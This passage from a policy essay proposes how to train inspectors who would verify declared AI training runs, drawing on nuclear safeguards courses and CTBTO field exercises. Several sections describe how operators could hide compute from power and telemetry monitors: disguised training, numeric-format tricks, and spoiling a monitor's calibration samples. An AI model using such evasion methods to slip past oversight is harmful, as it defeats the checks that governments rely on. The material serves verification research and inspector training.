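| Impure plutonium, calibration curve | 10.71 | ±32.1 | 11.98 |
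| Mixed uranium and plutonium oxide, calibration curve | 10.65 | ±32.0 | 4.49 |
| Mixed uranium and plutonium oxide, known-alpha method | 11.74 | ±35.2 | 3.95 |
| Uranium mass, with an added neutron source | 12.02 | ±36.1 | 10.59 |

Of the three detector types used in the course, sodium iodide gave the best enrichment results, although germanium separates gamma rays of similar energy far better. Bonner and colleagues attribute this to the sodium iodide detector's efficiency, since it often collects enough data in less than 100 seconds. An inspectorate could easily get worse measurements by buying the instrument with the best specifications. It can check for this by having the same people measure the same items with several instruments.

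Bonner and colleagues define the historical delta in two ways. In their introduction, it is the standard deviation of the percentage errors, a measure of their spread. For the enrichment results, they instead use the average size of the errors, whether too high or too low, and base the accepted gap on that. With sodium iodide, the average gives a band of ±10.4 per cent (they print 10.5), while the standard deviation would give ±17.3 per cent.

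For mixed oxide the effect is reversed. The average gives ±32 per cent, but if the uncertainty Bonner and colleagues report is the standard deviation of the errors, the scatter would give only about ±13.5 per cent. In that case, most of the measurements must have missed in the same direction by a similar amount, probably because of impurities in the Los Alamos samples. Instructors can correct a constant error like this once they notice it, but a wide band hides it.

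If the band is too narrow, inspectors will reject honest declarations because of ordinary measurement error. These rejections make work for everyone, but further tests can clear the items. Bonner and colleagues consider too wide a band more dangerous, because inspectors would then accept declarations they should reject. With a band of ±32 per cent, an operator could remove a quarter of the plutonium from a container of mixed oxide, and the inspector would still accept the declaration even if the measurement were perfect. For impure plutonium, Bonner and colleagues recommend an instrument that also counts neutrons arriving in threes, so that inspectors can estimate the effect of the impurities.

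These figures come from trainees in a classroom, who sometimes measured for much longer or shorter than they would on an inspection and whose calibrations covered an unusually wide range of enrichments. Bonner and colleagues tried to exclude unrealistic measurements and expected experienced practitioners to do better with at least some of the methods. The IAEA keeps separate records from real inspections for each method and material at each facility. An AI inspectorate would have no such records at first, so it would have to rely on its course results until it had some.

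### A laboratory for training runs

The AI equivalent would be a laboratory with real chips and a set of reference training runs whose true size the instructors know. The instructors would write the code, choose the model and count the data it processes, so they would not have to trust anyone's log. Each run would serve the same purpose as a container with a known mass of plutonium.

A single server with eight Nvidia H100 chips would be enough to begin with. It could train a model with 1 billion parameters (another name for weights) on 20 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. This would take about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or ten and a half hours at 40 per cent of the server's top speed. Instructors could start the run in the evening and hand out the records the next morning.

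The stock also needs runs that, like impure plutonium, are hard to measure. One could crash twice and resume from a saved copy, another could share its chips with customers' requests, and a third could use an unusual model design. A few runs should use several servers, because a single server cannot reproduce the delays that arise when thousands of chips wait for each other.

Trainees would measure every run in more than one way. They could read the chip's own counters, clamp a probe around its power cable and put a meter on the supply to the whole server. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used a household smart plug to check the power that a desktop computer's chip reported for 49 workloads. A class could repeat this in an afternoon and then discuss how an operator could tamper with the counters in ways that would not work on the plug.

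A very small version of this laboratory already exists. The engineering firm Amodo Design hosts an Nvidia H200 chip with a current probe attached, which researchers can use remotely. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 1,610 five-second traces on it for *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), and Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on it for *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). Both sets of recordings are public, so an instructor could build exercises from them now.

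The training laboratory should own its chips, because trainees need to change the clock speed and see how the power draw changes. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) could not fix the clock speed of the chips they measured because the computer's operator did not allow it. They had to take their estimate of one source of error from the literature instead.

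The laboratory could use models whose weights are public, as Gargiulo and Kulp did, and public training data. It would then have few secrets of its own, so it could admit foreign trainees more easily. The first teachers should be the people now developing these measurements, although there are few of them and teaching would interrupt their research.

A two-week course could follow the Los Alamos pattern. In the first week, trainees would measure runs of known size and learn how the readings change when the chip, the model or the clock speed changes. In the second, they would receive ten declarations. Two might understate the size of a run, one might describe training as inference, and one might be honest but have messy records. Trainees would accept each declaration, reject it or ask for more evidence, and instructors would mark the questions they asked as well as their final decisions.

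### Checking a declared run

Suppose a developer declares a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The usual estimate for the size of the run is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token. The declared run therefore needed about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

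The developer used 16,000 chips, each with a top speed of 989 × 10¹² operations per second, and states that they ran at 40 per cent of that speed. At that rate, the chips together performed 6.33 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so the run should have lasted about 995,000 seconds, or 11.5 days, but according to the logs they were busy for 20 days.

At the stated speed, the chips could have performed 1.09 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 20 days, or 74 per cent more than the declared run needed. The surplus of 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP is more than four times the limit in the draft treaty described earlier. The total would also cross the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, while the declared run stays below it. But an honest run at 23 per cent of top speed would leave the same logs. A trainee who reports a violation now has gone too far, and one who accepts 23 per cent without evidence has given up too soon. She should ask:

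- **What do the logs count as busy?** A scheduler may count chips as busy from the moment it reserves them, even while they wait for a repair.
- **What does the 40 per cent include?** To save memory, developers often have the chips repeat part of the calculation instead of storing the results. Repeating the whole prediction step raises the work from six operations to about eight. If 40 per cent refers to everything the chips did, the run would take 15.4 days.
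- **Did anything slow the run down?** Every training step has to wait for the slowest chip. In a review of earlier measurements, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, report that faults such as overheating and congested links can reduce the speed by tens of per cent for anything from tens of seconds to hours. Daily temperature changes account for only 1 to 2 per cent. To turn 11.5 days into 20, the run would have had to lose 42 per cent of its speed on average.
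- **How much work did the developer repeat after failures?** The dates of the saved copies should show where training went back to an earlier point.
- **What else ran on these chips?** The list of jobs may contain tests, abandoned experiments or a second model.

The saved copies are also the best evidence of speed, because developers normally record how many tokens the model had processed when they saved each one. A run that took 11.5 days would have processed about 15.1 million tokens per second, and one that took 20 days would have processed 8.7 million. If dated copies from the whole run show a steady rate of 8.7 million, the developer's figure of 40 per cent was probably wrong, but the declaration of the model may still be right.

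An operator could forge the dates, so the trainee should ask him to restart training from one of the copies while she watches for an hour. If the same chips process 15 million tokens per second, about 8.5 days remain unexplained, or 3.3 million chip-hours. Her report should state that figure and list the explanations she has ruled out. If the chips process 8.7 million tokens per second, she still has to check whether someone slowed them down for her visit.

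### From repeated trials to a tolerance

Whether a gap of 74 per cent is unusual depends on how accurately inspectors can estimate runs of known size. The laboratory could test this by having each of 12 trainees estimate ten reference runs from the kinds of records an operator would provide. The instructors would calculate the percentage error of all 120 estimates, using the true size in place of the declared value, and average the errors, ignoring their signs. If the average error is 12 per cent, the band is three times that, or 36 per cent, and the inspector does not accept the declaration in the example. If the average is 25 per cent, the band is 75 per cent and just includes the gap.

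The laboratory should also calculate the average error with the plus and minus signs kept. If trainees overestimate nearly every run by about 10 per cent, they may all be using the wrong top speed for the chip, which an instructor can correct in five minutes. The scatter that remains after this correction is a better basis for the tolerance.

Different kinds of runs need different tolerances, just as pure plutonium and mixed oxide do. A single tolerance averaged across simple and interrupted runs would be too wide for the simple runs and too narrow for the interrupted ones.

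The 120 estimates also tell the laboratory less about the scatter than their number suggests, because anything unusual about a run affects all twelve people who estimate it. If the estimates were all independent and their errors normally distributed, the laboratory would know the scatter to within about 6 per cent of its value, but the actual uncertainty is larger. It would be better to add new reference runs in every course and recalculate the scatter, as Bonner and colleagues planned to do at Los Alamos.

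### Published errors for AI measurements

Nobody appears to have published results like those from Los Alamos for AI, with many people estimating the size of training runs whose true size is known. Predicting how efficiently a given cluster should run a workload, and what its power draw should look like, is a closely related task that Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

The European Union already has an official tolerance for estimates of training compute. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for AI providers, which include an annex on the subject, let providers base their estimates on chip use or the model's design, but the figure must be accurate to within 30 per cent, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* and Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.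 With this margin, the run in the example could be as large as 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take 15 days at 40 per cent of top speed. But the rule applies to companies reporting their own runs, so it is little guide to how accurately an outsider could estimate them.

Power measurements give a much weaker estimate when the operator cheats. In their study of power draw and covert computation, Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated how much extra work an operator could hide from a verifier who knows only the total energy and the number format of the declared work. On Nvidia's A100 chips, the upper limit was 1.16 times what the machine could do in the same period at full speed. The limit can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a simpler number format, which the chip processes faster. They also carried out such a deception and hid work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity.

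A verifier who re-runs the declared work on her own hardware could lower the limit on hidden work from about 1 to 0.34 of the chips' full capacity, but only if she knows the clock speed of the operator's chips. Further assumptions about the kind of hidden work and the power that an idle chip draws lower it to 0.059. At full speed, the 16,000 chips in the example could perform 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 20 days. If the 0.059 figure applied to them, an operator could still hide up to 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to break the draft treaty's limit. This comparison is rough because the study measured another type of chip and did not extend its method to whole data centres.

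Researchers have had more success in recognising what kind of work a chip is doing. Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on data from the chips' counters, using 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other work. At that rate, a data centre running 1,000 jobs other than training would have about 31 false alarms. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest kinds of disguised training.

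Gargiulo and Kulp tested one chip with an external probe, which an operator cannot falsify through software. Their classifier was 97 per cent accurate at distinguishing training, inference and other computing on models it had not seen. The disguise that was hardest to detect interrupted long periods of inference with short updates to a small part of the model. A classifier trained on other disguises detected it 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power during an update raised the detection rate to at least 98 per cent.

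A meter on the supply to a whole data centre would be easier to install. Kimpson and colleagues simulated such a meter and detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. An operator could hide training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations by varying the amount of work in each step widely. Over a full day, the method still detected at least 87 per cent of these runs. In small experiments, training this way also required 93 to 267 per cent more computation to reach the same result.

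These studies suggest that an inspector can often tell that a training run took place, but cannot yet determine its size from power measurements alone. A course should therefore teach trainees to treat a classifier's result as a reason to ask questions, and to estimate the size of a run from logs, saved copies of the model and supervised re-runs.

### Software can change and radioactive decay cannot

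An operator who shields a container of plutonium or mixes in something that emits neutrons still cannot change how often plutonium-240 splits or the energy of the gamma rays from uranium-235. *NDA Instruments of the Safeguards Training Program* (Summerscales, 2026) compares these gamma rays to a fingerprint because their energies are unique to each isotope. A well-kept plutonium standard from 1980 can still be useful today if the laboratory corrects for decay.

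The energy a chip uses for one operation has no such fixed value. Kimpson and colleagues measured between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules per operation, a difference of about 25 times. Most of the difference came from the number format. Within a single 16-bit format, the numbers the chip multiplied and their place in memory still changed the energy used by a factor of two. The operator controls all of these factors. When four chips of the same type did the same work, their energy use agreed to within 2 to 3 per cent. The chips themselves are therefore reasonably uniform, but an inspector does not know exactly what work they did.

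A historical delta for training runs would therefore have a serious weakness, because instructors calculate it from runs in which nobody is trying to deceive the trainees. It shows how large honest mistakes usually are. A dishonest operator can study the same figures, choose a violation small enough to fall within the tolerance, and slow the honest work to make room for it. He can also change his methods after the inspectorate has set the tolerance.

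The laboratory should therefore record results for honest and disguised runs separately. It could produce the disguised runs as Rahman and Tajdari did. In each of five rounds, they looked for ways to fool their classifier and then retrained it on the results. Half of a class could spend two days hiding a run while the other half prepares to find it, and then they could swap roles. The laboratory would add any new methods of deception to the reference runs for the next class.

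Kimpson's experiment would make another good exercise. He built a monitor that learns what a chip's declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. With clean recordings, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. He set the alarm level using 340 five-second samples of declared work. When he added 18 samples of training to them, the monitor missed every sample of one well-hidden run and raised no alarm on honest work.

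Trainees could receive a monitor spoiled in this way and have to decide whether it works. Testing it on ordinary AI training runs would not expose the fault, because the monitor in Kimpson's experiment still caught more than 99 per cent of them. Trainees would have to test it on runs that closely resemble the declared work, or ask who controlled the chip during the original recordings. Nuclear inspectors similarly check their detectors with a known source, but that source does not have to reproduce what a clever opponent might do.

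Chips also change faster than plutonium. A delta measured on H100 chips may be wrong for their successors, so the laboratory would need new hardware every few years, and new reference runs whenever training methods change. Los Alamos has a milder form of this problem. Marc Ruch, who directs its programme, wants samples of new reactor fuels before they appear in ordinary plants, so that instructors can prepare.

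### Dependence on one state's laboratory

The IAEA relies on Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, to teach its inspectors to measure nuclear material. The laboratory developed most of the instruments used in the course and the original version of the software that interprets neutron counts. In 2009, the US State Department paid for the training through a support programme for IAEA safeguards. The arrangement has lasted more than four decades, and in 2023 Los Alamos even created a course for the Chinese nuclear authorities. But a budget cut or a change in visa policy in Washington could leave the IAEA without its main measurement course.

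Under an AI agreement, the United States would itself be inspected. China might suspect that an American laboratory taught inspectors to recognise every trick except those that American companies use. It might also object to tolerances set by measuring only American chips. American officials would have the same doubts about a laboratory in China.

It would be better to have at least three laboratories, one in the United States, one in China and one elsewhere, and to send each class to two of them. Each laboratory should own both American and Chinese chips, as far as export rules allow. The IAEA similarly spreads its sample analysis across a network that includes 18 laboratories outside Austria.

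Reference runs have a great advantage over plutonium here because anyone can copy them. The laboratories could exchange code, data and settings, repeat each other's runs on the same type of chip and compare the results. If one laboratory kept reporting a lower power draw or a longer running time, the others could look for the cause. This would require three sets of chips and three teams of instructors, and the field hardly has enough people for one team.

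### Choosing the tolerance

Even with perfect data from the laboratories, somebody would have to decide how much error to accept. The table assumes that honest estimates follow a bell curve around the true value, with a standard deviation of 12 per cent, and that the inspectorate judges 200 honest declarations a year.

| Standard deviation | Accepted gap | False alarms among 200 honest declarations a year | Chance of noticing a run 30 per cent larger than declared |
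|---|---|---|---|
| 12 per cent | ±24 per cent | About 9 | 69 per cent |
| 12 per cent | ±36 per cent | About one every two years | 31 per cent |
| 6 per cent | ±18 per cent | About one every two years | 98 per cent |

Laboratory measurements can supply every number in the first two rows, but the choice between the rows depends on which error a government most wants to avoid. A government that fears a rival's secret run would prefer the narrower band and accept nine false alarms, while one that mostly worries about harassment of its companies would prefer the wider band. Rahman and Tajdari expect users of their classifier to differ in the same way, and users can adjust its alarm level without retraining it. A regulator looking for covert training would want to catch every run, while a company that rents out chips would want to avoid flagging honest customers.

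In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two countries also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

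Daley expects similar disputes over a limit on training runs. Governments would have to agree on the smallest secret run that the inspectorate must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Opponents of an agreement could present every imaginable deception as proof that verification is impossible. Measurements from a training laboratory would make this harder, especially if both sides had agreed in advance which deceptions to test and independent teams had reproduced the results. Negotiators could then debate whether a known chance of missing a violation was acceptable.

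The last row of the table shows why the laboratory still matters politically. If better methods halve the scatter, the inspectorate can catch nearly all runs 30 per cent too large without raising more false alarms. But the improvement may depend on evidence a host is reluctant to share, such as saved copies of a model or permission to re-run part of its training. Daley warns that a government that fears espionage will restrict access, and that the resulting uncertainty will lead the other side to demand even more. Negotiators would therefore have to settle the tolerance and the inspectors' access together.

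## Exercises at mock facilities

An inspector who measures training runs accurately in a laboratory may still fail on a real inspection, where she has little time and her host answers only the questions she thinks to ask. At a mock facility, she can make mistakes without wrongly accusing a real government. Instructors prepare the site, so they know what there is to find, and other people play the inspected state. The CTBTO held its first such field experiment in 1999, according to its *On-Site Inspection Exercises*. The CTBTO's work is the best guide to building these exercises, but it doesn't reliably show how often inspectors would catch a violation.

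### Who builds an exercise and who plays in it

A CTBTO exercise imitates the inspection that would follow a suspected nuclear explosion. *Testing the CTBT Final Verification Measure* (2013), a CTBTO brochure, describes the steps. A state asks for an inspection, and the treaty's Executive Council has 96 hours to decide. The team must reach the suspected state within six days of the request. It then has three days to negotiate with its host, check its equipment and set up a base. The inspection may last 60 days, or 130 if the Council extends it. When it ends, the inspectors have 24 hours to go through their preliminary findings with the host. They report facts, and the Council judges whether anyone broke the treaty.

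Five groups of people take part in the imitation, and they must not all know the same things.

- **Scenario writers** invent the suspicious event and decide what evidence it would have left. For the 2026 exercise in Namibia, the CTBTO gave this job to an outside task force of experts from member states, as Summers and Bramnik explain in *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*. The task force chose the sites, predicted what the inspectors would do each day and prepared the data that their instruments would seem to produce. Other experts then reviewed the scenario.
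- **The control team** knows the truth and runs the game. It feeds in events and messages, called injects, to speed the inspectors up, disturb them or steer them back towards the exercise's aims.
- **The inspection team** consists of surrogate inspectors, experts whom states nominate and the CTBTO trains.
- **The host team** plays the inspected state. In Namibia, further participants played the states that had asked for the inspection.
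- **Outside evaluators** read the documents, watch, interview participants and hand out questionnaires.

Within these limits, participants make their own decisions and deal with the consequences, an approach exercise planners call free play. If the inspectors spend three days in the wrong valley, they lose that time unless the control team steps in.

### Kazakhstan and the build-up exercises

The first exercise to combine all the parts of an inspection took place in September 2008 at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons. The treaty permits 17 inspection techniques, but the team could fully practise only four. The table is based on Summers and Bramnik's list for the three large exercises.

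| Exercise | Techniques fully used or available | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan 2008 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Jordan 2014 | 15 fully or partly | (included at left) | 2 |
| Namibia 2026 (planned) | 14 | 3 | 0 |

Some of the gaps were basic. The CTBTO had no procedure for inspectors who search the ground by eye, and the team could not measure radioactive xenon, a gas that may seep out of the ground after an underground explosion. For the exercise in Jordan, the organisation wrote the missing procedure, tightened the custody of photographs and raised the number of seismic stations from 30 to 50.

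It also began practising one phase of an inspection at a time before holding another large exercise. The first build-up exercise, in Vienna in April 2012, covered the launch. The second, in September, covered the team's arrival and departure, and involved more than ninety people, 65 tonnes of equipment and 17 tents. A third, in Hungary in 2013, covered the search.

Eighty-three people met in Vienna to review the first two exercises. They concluded that logistics and planning had improved a good deal since Kazakhstan, but that health and safety and equipment checks at the base needed more attention (Sweeney, 2013, *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-20*). The review also found that the September exercise could not test whether inspectors could turn measurements into a sound report, because they had practised writing up their findings without having measured anything. The organisers added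 this step to the exercise in Hungary, which they scheduled about 18 months before the one in Jordan to leave time for corrections.

An AI inspectorate should copy this sequence. A team that has never negotiated access or packed its own equipment will spend a large exercise learning those skills, and its instructors will find out little about whether it can detect a false declaration.

### Jordan, 2014

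The second large exercise ran from 3 November to 9 December 2014 beside the Dead Sea. The team began with a search area of nearly 1,000 square kilometres, satellite images and archive material. It flew over the area, set out seismic sensors, looked for disturbed ground and measured radiation. This narrowed the search to just over 20 patches, which the inspectors examined more closely. At one of them they detected radioactive substances that pointed to a nuclear explosion, and geophysical measurements there supported the finding. This account comes from the team's leader, Gregor Malich, as reported in *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (Stapp 2014).

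Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, said the exercise had shown that it was "absolutely hopeless to try to hide a nuclear explosion from us", but one successful search can't support that claim. John Walker, who led the evaluation, was more careful. His preliminary assessment called the exercise successful "on its own terms" and better than both the Kazakhstan exercise and the three build-up exercises. Sweeney's report names a John Walker among the discussion leaders at the 2012 workshop, which helped to plan the Jordan exercise. If this is the same man, the field was too small to supply an evaluator who had no part in the preparations. An AI inspectorate would have the same difficulty, but could borrow evaluators with no stake in the result from the OPCW or the CTBTO.

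The exercise in Jordan left out some of the hardest parts of an inspection. The plan allowed 22 days for the search instead of the treaty's 60, so the exercise could not show how a team works in its seventh week. About 150 tonnes of equipment travelled by sea and air after four years of preparation. In a real inspection, the equipment would have to arrive with the team six days after an unexpected request. Gordon MacLeod, who managed the exercise, had told the 2012 workshop that the exercises in Hungary and Jordan would not rehearse the full launch. The CTBTO tested new launch procedures in a one-week exercise in 2019, but held it in Vienna.

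The gap could matter more for AI, because an operator can stop a training run in a minute, whereas a desert changes little in six days. An exercise that gives the host months of notice would teach participants little about short-notice inspections, so at least some drills should involve a telephone call in the morning and a visit that afternoon.

### Hungary in 2024 and Namibia in 2026

Before its third large exercise, the CTBTO went back to practising the parts of an inspection separately. In 2022 and 2023 it rehearsed working in mountains, using the field laboratory and handling data. It also held two tabletop exercises for its senior managers, in which they talked through a case. In a real inspection, these managers would have to make quick decisions that they never face in ordinary years.

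A three-week exercise in Hungary followed in 2024. According to Scoop's *High-level Visit Offers Behind The Scenes Look At CTBTO Build-Up Exercise* (2024), more than 130 people from 42 countries took part, including 40 inspectors. They brought nearly 100 tonnes of equipment and searched 382 square kilometres. More than two other people were needed for every inspector, which is a useful rule of thumb. Afterwards, 76 experts from 41 states spent five days reviewing the lessons, according to CTBTO's *Lessons learned to action*, which describes the meeting but not the faults the experts found.

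The CTBTO held the large exercise in the Erongo region of Namibia from 10 October to 20 November 2026, a year later than planned. CTBTO (2025) expected about 250 participants and 150 tonnes of equipment. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, told the newspaper Kommersant that the experts came from more than 60 countries, including Russia (Chernenko, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*). An international group had written the scenario and placed physical evidence on the ground. By mid-October the teams were searching about 900 square kilometres for the planted sites. Hartman (2026), in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, put the cost at 150 million Namibian dollars, or N$600,000 per participant.

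The exercise involved no nuclear material, and the inspectors worked with artificial data, according to Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026). But the exercise area stretched past the Rössing mine and included soil that is naturally rich in uranium. This makes it a better test than an empty desert, because inspectors have to tell ordinary radiation from the traces of an explosion. For the same reason, a mock data centre needs some unusual but innocent features that inspectors have to tell from signs of a violation.

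No evaluation of the Namibian exercise appears to have been published by early December 2026. Africanews reported on it while the search was under way, but gave no findings. After the exercise in Jordan, the CTBTO and its member states planned to spend a year reviewing the lessons, so a full account of the Namibian one may not come before late 2027. The closest thing to an outside view so far is a paper by Federica Petrucci and three other young researchers, who compared the exercises in Kazakhstan and Jordan. They recommended better logistics and data integration, and more places for young professionals, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper*.

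### Following a warhead without seeing inside it

Two series of exercises tested whether outside inspectors can confirm that a state has dismantled a nuclear warhead. Inspectors looking for a nuclear test may photograph the ground and take samples, but they could not do this with a warhead, because its design is secret and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to help others acquire such weapons. The warhead exercises are closer to AI verification than a search for a nuclear test is, because a data centre also contains things that the host will not show inspectors.

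Britain and Norway began working together on verifying warhead dismantlement in 2007. For an exercise in Norway in June 2009, they reversed their real positions. Norwegians played Torland, a state with nuclear weapons, and British experts played inspectors from Luvania, a state without them. The inspectors used seals, records and radiation measurements to follow a mock warhead through dismantlement. It contained a radioactive cobalt source in place of plutonium. The two countries also built an information barrier, a detector that analyses the radiation from a closed container and shows only a green or a red light.

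The inspectors could follow the object from one stage to the next, but they had no comparable way to prove that it had been a real weapon when they first saw it. Specialists call this the initialisation problem. In December 2010 the partners held a second exercise in Britain. This time they kept their real roles and concentrated on how inspectors could work inside a site with strict security.

France and Germany organised the other series, NuDiVe (nuclear disarmament verification), at the research centre in Jülich, Germany. They held the first exercise in September 2019 and a second, which built on it, in April 2022. The dismantlement took place in a closed area, out of the inspectors' sight. The inspectors checked the area before and after the work and monitored what passed in and out, so that nobody could remove nuclear material unnoticed.

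Both ideas apply to AI. A host might keep one hall closed because it contains a secret chip design, and inspectors could count the servers and cables that enter and leave it. The initialisation problem arises when a developer presents a model for testing, because a perfect record of what happened to the model after the inspectors arrived doesn't prove that customers use the same one. Exercises should therefore begin before the inspectors seal anything, so that they practise confirming what they are about to seal.

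Each series had two rounds, too few to show how often inspectors would be deceived. The exercises could show where a procedure fails, and a first AI exercise should aim to do the same.

### A mock data centre

No exercise of this kind for AI appears to have taken place in 2025 or 2026, at least in public. The two-day event in Uppsala was held to design an inspectorate and had no site to inspect. Rahman and Tajdari's five rounds of disguise and detection were similar in spirit, but they tested a classifier rather than inspectors. Nobody has published an account of a team inspecting a data centre to decide whether a declaration was true.

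The specification below is a proposal with illustrative figures. The site is too large for inspectors to check everything in a day, but a university or government laboratory could house it.

| Part of the site | Specification |
|---|---|
| Main hall | 80 racks holding 320 servers, each with places for eight chips |
| Working hardware | 20 servers with 160 chips, drawing about 160 kilowatts |
| Retired hardware | 300 servers, switched off, with their original labels and boards |
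| Declaration | Floor plan, list of every server and chip, summary of all training runs in the past four weeks |
| Records | Purchase, repair and transfer papers, register of computing jobs, meter readings, door log, staff rota |
| Closed areas | One customer's cage and one room with trade secrets |
| People | Eight inspectors, eight hosts, four controllers, four evaluators |
| Length | Five days on site, then two days for the report |

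Hardware inspectors count, open casings and read labels, and they can practise most of this on retired servers, which cost little compared with new ones because data centres discard them. Training-run analysts need working chips. A mock site with 160 chips, as in the earlier inventory example, would need about six months to reach even the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the exercise should set its own lower limit. If that limit were 5 × 10²² FLOP, the site could break it in nine days.

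The records must come from real operation. The staff should run the 20 servers for four weeks before the inspectors arrive, with ordinary jobs, breakdowns and repairs. Records that an instructor invents tend to be too tidy, and trainees soon learn that any untidy entry was planted.

Half of the host team should run data centres for a living. The others play a manager, a lawyer and the officials who escort the inspectors. Most of the hosts should not know what the control team has planted, because few employees would know about a real violation. Trainees need to meet both escorts who have nothing to hide and escorts who are acting, because the two answer differently.

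The closed areas at a mock facility should usually contain no violation. If they always contain one, graduates will treat legitimate secrecy as evidence of a violation. The organisers should write rules for managed access into the exercise's mock treaty to set how much of a closed area trainees may see.

### What to plant

Four types of violation cover most of what the hardware inspector and the training-run analyst have to detect:

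- **Missing chips.** The declaration lists chips that are no longer on site.
- **False records.** A register, repair paper or meter reading does not match what happened.
- **An undeclared room.** The building contains computing equipment in a place that the floor plan omits.
- **An under-reported run.** A training run took place, but it was larger than the operator declared.

As in the inventory test described earlier, the control team also plants one innocent difference for each violation, such as a storeroom that the architect forgot to draw. It writes down every planted fact, the evidence for it, and what a correct report would contain. It should give the evaluators a digital fingerprint of this file before the inspection begins, so that nobody can later claim that a missed item was never part of the exercise.

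Exercise designers need to think as carefully about the size of each violation as about its type. Suppose five of the 320 servers are missing their chips. The sampling formula from the basic course gives 144 as the number of servers the team must open to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. Opening that many takes four people three hours. If only one server were affected, the team would have to open 304. An exercise with a single altered server would therefore mostly test the inspectors' patience, while one with a hundred would be too easy to distinguish good inspectors from poor ones.

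### How many violations must they find?

Suppose a class of inspectors faces 22 planted violations, each independent of the others, and finds them all. If the inspectors' true detection rate were only 90 per cent, the chance of such a clean result would be:

0.9²² ≈ 0.098

This probability is just under 10 per cent, so the result supports a detection rate of at least 90 per cent, at 90 per cent confidence. For 95 per cent confidence, the class must find 29 out of 29, because 0.9²⁸ is slightly above 0.05.

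Requiring inspectors to find every planted violation is a harsh standard. Inspectors who find 97% of violations would still fail a test with 22 planted violations about half the time. The inspectorate can allow an occasional miss if it plants more violations.

| Misses allowed | Violations needed for 90 per cent confidence | Violations needed for 95 per cent confidence | Chance that inspectors with a true rate of 97 per cent pass (at 90 per cent confidence) |
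|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 29 | 51 per cent |
| 1 | 38 | 46 | 68 per cent |
| 2 | 52 | 61 | 80 per cent |

The organisers must choose a row before they start. If they begin with 22, see one miss and then continue to 38, they give the class a second chance that the figures don't account for.

Large exercises can't supply these numbers. Finding the truth in three exercises out of three would support a detection rate of only 46 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, because 0.46³ is about 0.1. A single success, like the one in Jordan, supports 10 per cent. The CTBTO has held three large exercises in 18 years, an average of nine years apart. At that pace, completing 22 would take 189 years, and at Namibia's cost they would cost N$3.3 billion in total.

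It is tempting to plant 11 violations in each of two large exercises instead. But these are not independent. The same people look for all 11, with the same plan and the same tired team leader, and if they misread the floor plan on Monday they may miss four violations by Friday. Statisticians correct for this with a standard formula:

effective number = total number ÷ (1 + (number per exercise − 1) × correlation)

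The correlation ranges from 0, when missing one violation doesn't change the chance of missing another, to 1, when the team finds either all the violations or none. If the correlation is 0.3, which is a guess, the 22 violations provide as much evidence as about five and a half independent ones. Finding all 22 would support a detection rate of about 66 per cent.

Small drills avoid most of the problem. Two inspectors have half a day in a room with a few racks to decide whether a short declaration is true. Before each drill, the control team tosses a coin to decide whether to plant a violation. With two rooms and two sessions a day, a class of 12 could complete 44 drills in 11 working days. The instructors should vary the room, the records and the hosts, and pairs who have finished must not talk to pairs who are waiting.

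The class result comes from only six pairs of trainees. If one pair finds everything in its exercises and another finds half, the average doesn't accurately describe either pair. The inspectorate should therefore publish the result for the class but use each pair's own results to decide who needs more training.

The average can also hide a weakness in detecting one type of violation. If the 22 violations include about five or six of each type, finding all five undeclared rooms supports a detection rate of only 63 per cent for that type. To show 90 per cent for each of the four types, the inspectorate would need 88 violations, or about four classes' worth of drills. It could collect these over two years if the drills stayed comparable.

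### Separating bad luck from bad work

An inspector can do everything right and still miss a violation. If the inspectorate accepts a 5 per cent chance that the random sample contains no altered server, a team that makes no mistakes has only about a 32 per cent chance (0.95²²) of finding all of 22 such violations. Similarly, with the ±36 per cent tolerance discussed earlier, a team whose estimates have a standard deviation of 12 per cent would detect a training run 50 per cent larger than declared about 88 per cent of the time.

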